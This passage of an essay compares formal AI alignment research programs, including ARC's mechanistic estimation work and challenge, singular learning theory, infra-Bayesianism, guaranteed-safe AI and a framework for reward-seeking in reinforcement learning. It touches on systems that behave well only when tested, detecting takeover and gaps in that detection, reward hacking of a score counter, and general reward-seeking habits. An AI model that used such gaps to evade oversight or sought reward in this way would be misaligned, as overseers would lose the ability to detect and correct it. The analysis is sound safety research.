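Separating these explanations from the traits would require formalisms that came from well-funded laboratories and faded. Iterated amplification, a scheme for building up human oversight from many smaller judgments, would be a good candidate to examine. Christiano, Amodei and a colleague tested it at OpenAI in the same year as debate, so the two had the same sponsor and timing.

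The Alignment Project could provide a larger comparison. It funded about 60 projects, while Irving's team had found about 100 applications very promising, which suggests that some good proposals went unfunded. In a few years, someone could check whether outsiders build on the funded work more often than on similar work the fund turned down. The comparison would be imperfect because the fund presumably chose the strongest proposals, and some rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere.

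The government had promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026, but the fund is closed to applications and the institute now says a similar program is unlikely this year. If complexity theorists keep publishing on debate after the current grants run out, that would be evidence that they are interested in the problems and not only the money.

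## Current formal programs judged by the same traits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that also works on heuristic estimators, wants to predict a neural network's average behavior by analyzing its weights instead of running it. The UK's Alignment Project has helped pay for this program, in which ARC gives outsiders unusually definite questions. Researchers in four other active programs also hope that mathematics will make AI safer, but the programs differ a lot in how close they are to experiments and to real training.

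### The matching sampling principle

Suppose developers have a detector that labels each output of a model as catastrophic or harmless, and they want to train the model until catastrophes almost never happen. They need to know how likely a catastrophe is, but they can learn little from a million runs about an event that happens once in a billion. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is $10^{-18}$, so estimating it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

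ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, generalizes this. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context that selects one question about the network. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every choice of weights has an explanation $\pi$ about as long as the weights or shorter, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

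1. $\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)$ takes about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, or less.
2. Averaged over contexts, its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output, which is what $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples would achieve.
3. The estimator is *mechanistic*.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error can be at most 1/10,000 of the variance. The contexts prevent an explanation from simply containing the answer, which would be enough if it only had to cover one question.

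The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a function has 1,024 possible inputs, a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs checked. Sampling would put the average at 1. Without an explanation for the 1s, a mechanistic estimator would keep the estimate of 0 for the other 924 inputs and put the average at 100/1,024, or about 0.1. This seems perverse for an ordinary function, but it makes sense for a system that might behave well only when tested.

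The bare principle is very hard to refute. If an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC reasons that the explanation must have been incomplete, and nobody can search all possible explanations. A stronger version, which ARC calls "train and explain", can fail more clearly. It requires an algorithm that tracks training and builds the explanation in about the same time as training takes. If explaining and training used equal compute, developers would need twice as much compute to get a model whose rare failures they could estimate.

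### An estimator for random networks

The strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest deep networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs.

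Their method tracks *cumulants*, numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and works through the network:

1. At each matrix multiplication, it updates the cumulants by an exact rule.
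2. At each ReLU, it expands the function in a series of polynomials and uses the first terms to estimate the new cumulants.
3. After the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

A tiny network shows where the error comes from. Two hidden neurons each apply the ReLU to their own standard normal input, so each output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. An output neuron subtracts half the second output from the first and applies another ReLU. Its input has a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.43. If we treat this input as normally distributed, the neuron's average output is 0.37, but the exact answer is 0.32. Tracking third-order and higher cumulants can correct such errors. The errors also shrink in wide random networks, because a sum over hundreds of neurons is much closer to normal than a sum over two.

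For a fixed depth and large width $n$, Wu's team proved that the method reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs and a small enough error target. In tests on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

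The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. So few samples would usually include no such event. This result is the closest to ARC's purpose, although the event was only a neuron's value exceeding 3.

### From random to trained weights

Random weights make the problem easier because high-order cumulants tend to be small, so the algorithm can ignore them. Training selects weights for their effect on the network's output, so the cumulants that the algorithm ignores may be large in a trained network. ARC is betting that researchers can start from an estimator for random networks and adapt it at each step of training.

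The bet has little support so far. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees stop applying once training begins.

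*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how far researchers are from fully explaining the networks their methods are meant for, which have trillions of parameters. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and they have only partly explained one with 432 despite substantial work. Their standard of explanation is demanding, and a rough account may be enough for other purposes.

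### The estimation challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to beat the estimator on random networks, with more than $150,000 in prizes. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed amount of computation. ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

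The first main phase didn't support this. On its networks, which were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey compiled with a language model's help, describes a mechanistic entry whose error was 77 percent lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times that of a method that runs the network on carefully spaced inputs. The same team reduced the error of a sampled estimate by about 18 percent by correcting it with a mechanistic calculation. Mechanistic methods may be more useful as a supplement to sampling than as a replacement.

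For the second phase, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give ARC's approach a better chance. Wu's team conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order $K$ in a network with $L$ layers of width $n$ gives an error, relative to the variance, of at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. With $K = 3$ and ignoring the constant, this bound is 1/512 for the first phase and about 1/262,000 for the second. The computing budget in both phases allows about 65,000 ordinary runs, and sampling that many inputs gives a relative error of about 1/65,000. The conjecture is therefore consistent with ARC's method losing in the first phase, and it allows for a win in the second. The second-phase networks also have the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks on which ARC's method had already won.

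Entries closed on October 17, 2026. If sampling also dominates on the wider networks, that will be worse news for ARC than the first phase was, but it wouldn't refute the theorem, which concerns the limit of large width. If mechanistic methods win, that would confirm progress on random networks but wouldn't answer the harder question about trained ones.

### What ARC hasn't built yet

*A Mike's-Eye View* lists four ingredients that ARC's plan needs and a fifth that is optional. Only the first, a wide range of mechanistic estimators, has substantial results. Its author, who speaks for himself and not for ARC, is frank about the rest:

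- **Finding structure.** ARC needs to notice structure as training adds it and turn it into an explanation. It doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this kind, and the author says continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".
- **Real data.** The theorems assume inputs from a known distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of what people type into a chatbot. ARC has spent very little time on this.
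- **Something to align to.** The plan needs a mathematical function that scores how good an outcome is. The author considers this the most neglected part.
- **Detecting anomalies.** Ideally, one could tell when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons. Nobody has turned this optional ingredient into a well-defined conjecture.

A reader of Christiano's announcement that he was returning to ARC objected that the third gap can't be closed from inside a network, because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on that person and the situation and can't be determined from the weights alone. In response to a related question, ARC said that an estimator doesn't need the concept of intent. For example, its estimate of a chess program's chance of winning would be lower when the program isn't trying. Its estimate of the chance that an investigation finds something horribly wrong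 would be higher when a model starts to seize control. ARC concedes that this wouldn't catch a takeover that no investigation could detect.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon through training. If ARC fails, he sees a significant probability that it will find this out within 6 to 12 months. Few founders of the nine older formalisms made claims that critics could check so easily.

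### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory also describes trained networks, but it asks which solutions training tends to find. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models in which many settings of the parameters do the same thing, as they do in neural networks. Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient* $\lambda$. Roughly, if $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then

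$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

For a model with one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the learning coefficient is 1/2. For a loss of $w^4$, which has a flatter minimum, it is 1/4. If the permitted loss becomes 10,000 times smaller, the volume of weights that stay within it shrinks 100-fold in the first case and only 10-fold in the second.

Watanabe's main result implies that a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples favors solutions that approximately minimize $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $L$ is the average loss and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a learning coefficient 10 lower. The learner favors the simpler, less accurate solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, and then it switches. Such a switch could change the learner's behavior in a way that a developer would want to predict.

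Researchers have measured a local version of the coefficient in small transformers, the type of network behind language models, and found that its changes during training line up with stages in what the models learn. The program's weak point is that networks learn by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Its defenders can reply that the measurements work anyway, but that reply would be weaker if the coefficient gave no warning of changes that loss curves and behavioral tests miss.

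### Infra-Bayesian learning theory

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. In the simplest version, a belief is a set $B$ of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent picks the policy with the best guaranteed result:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in B}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U].$$

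Suppose one slot machine pays out between 40 and 60 percent of the time, at a rate that can change every round, and another between 48 and 50 percent. The agent plays the second machine because its minimum rate is higher. Learning is harder because the agent has to discover these ranges by playing. In 2024 Kosoy proved limits on how much such an agent loses while learning, for certain classes of these "imprecise bandits", and a paper on robust bandits followed in October 2026.

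Experiments on language models have played little part in this work. The most damaging result would probably be mathematical, such as a proof that no efficient algorithm can learn this way from hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world. Caution can also leave the agent with no basis for choosing, because every policy has the same guarantee if the set includes a world in which every action ends in the same disaster.

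### Guaranteed-safe AI

The guaranteed-safe approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system's actions meet the specification in that model. It doesn't try to predict a network. ARIA, a UK government research funder, built its Safeguarded AI programme around this plan. For example, an AI system might propose how to balance an electricity grid, and operators would use the proposal only if it came with a proof that no line would overload.

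Engineers already prove properties of software, where the specification can be precise and the "world" is a computer. Nobody has a comparable proof for a general-purpose assistant. If a certified system caused harm because its world model left something out, that would count heavily against the broad version of the plan. Hand-drawn causal influence diagrams have the same problem on a smaller scale. Defenders reply that a written model at least lets people inspect the assumptions, whereas a test leaves most of them implicit. This is a good reply for a power grid but a weaker one for an assistant whose effects depend on how millions of people respond to it.

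### The dynamics of reinforcement learning

The newest program most closely resembles how companies train their models. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

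A simplified calculation makes the prediction plausible. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of seeking reward can each be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced at most 10 times, while the general habit can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. The prediction is unwelcome because developers often add variety in the hope of better behavior. Outside groups could easily test it by varying the number of environments at fixed computation. If reward-seeking didn't increase with the number of environments, that would be strong evidence against the framework.

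### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems proved major open theorems in 2026, so proofs are becoming easier to produce for all five programs. One of those theorems, the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in November 2026, bears on an example of ARC's. *A Mike's-Eye View* marks each number up to $2^{30}$ as +1 or −1 according to whether it has an even or odd number of prime factors, and estimates the average by treating the marks like independent coin flips. The essay cites the Riemann hypothesis as support for that treatment. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the marks grows no faster than about the square root of how many there are, as it would for coin flips, though this is weaker than full independence. The proof therefore supports an estimate ARC had already made, but it doesn't help define a mechanistic estimator.

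The older cases show the same division. A proof checker could have caught the error in the 2025 debate theorem, but not the problem with the first definitions of an incentive in causal influence diagrams, because the theorems built on them were correct.

Easier proofs also weaken one of the five tests. When a theorem took months to prove, an outsider who proved one had shown that the formalism was worth months of work. If a model can produce 50 extensions of a definition overnight, new results are only weak evidence that anyone needs them. Use by developers and contact with experiments then become better evidence.

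ARC is trying to exploit the change. It is hiring someone to automate its research, and it encouraged contestants to use language models because improving a well-defined score is easy to delegate to them. ARC warned that contestants could hack its counter of computing operations, so to protect the score, the second phase banned all computation outside the counter. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* describe a separate prize, which people still have to judge, for methods that improve understanding. For this prize, ARC is less interested in heavy sampling and opaque code written by language models.

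### A conditional forecast

The table compares the five programs on the earlier traits. It also covers whether each program poses definite questions that outsiders can settle, a property that showed up in the closest comparisons.

| Program | Kind | Contact with experiments | Breadth of aim | Distance from real training | Definite questions for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sampling principle | Descriptive | Yes, mostly on random networks | Broad | Long | Yes |
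| Singular learning theory | Descriptive | Yes, on small networks | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Design | Little | Broad | Long | Yes, mathematical ones |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Design | In narrow domains | Broad | Long | In narrow domains |
| Dynamics of reinforcement learning | Descriptive | Testable predictions | Narrow | Short | Yes |

The nine cases are weak evidence, but if contact with experiments matters as much as they suggest, singular learning theory and the reinforcement learning framework have the best prospects. The reinforcement learning framework most resembles the overoptimization laws. The mathematics of infra-Bayesianism would stay within a small group, as that of logical induction did. Guaranteed-safe AI would last where engineers can write down the specification, but lose users as a plan for general assistants. ARC's estimator would probably survive as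 a numerical method even if the plan around it failed. That plan depends on whether anyone can completely explain a small trained network.

Defenders of the more distant programs can fairly object that these traits favor theories about today's systems, when the point is to prepare for later ones. Christiano makes a similar argument. He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he wants an alternative ready by then. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of a takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent, which he thinks few other projects of its size can match. MIRI also argued in 2014 for preparing early, but ARC has a public contest, a set of tiny networks it can't yet explain, and a director who expects that a failure could become clear within a year.
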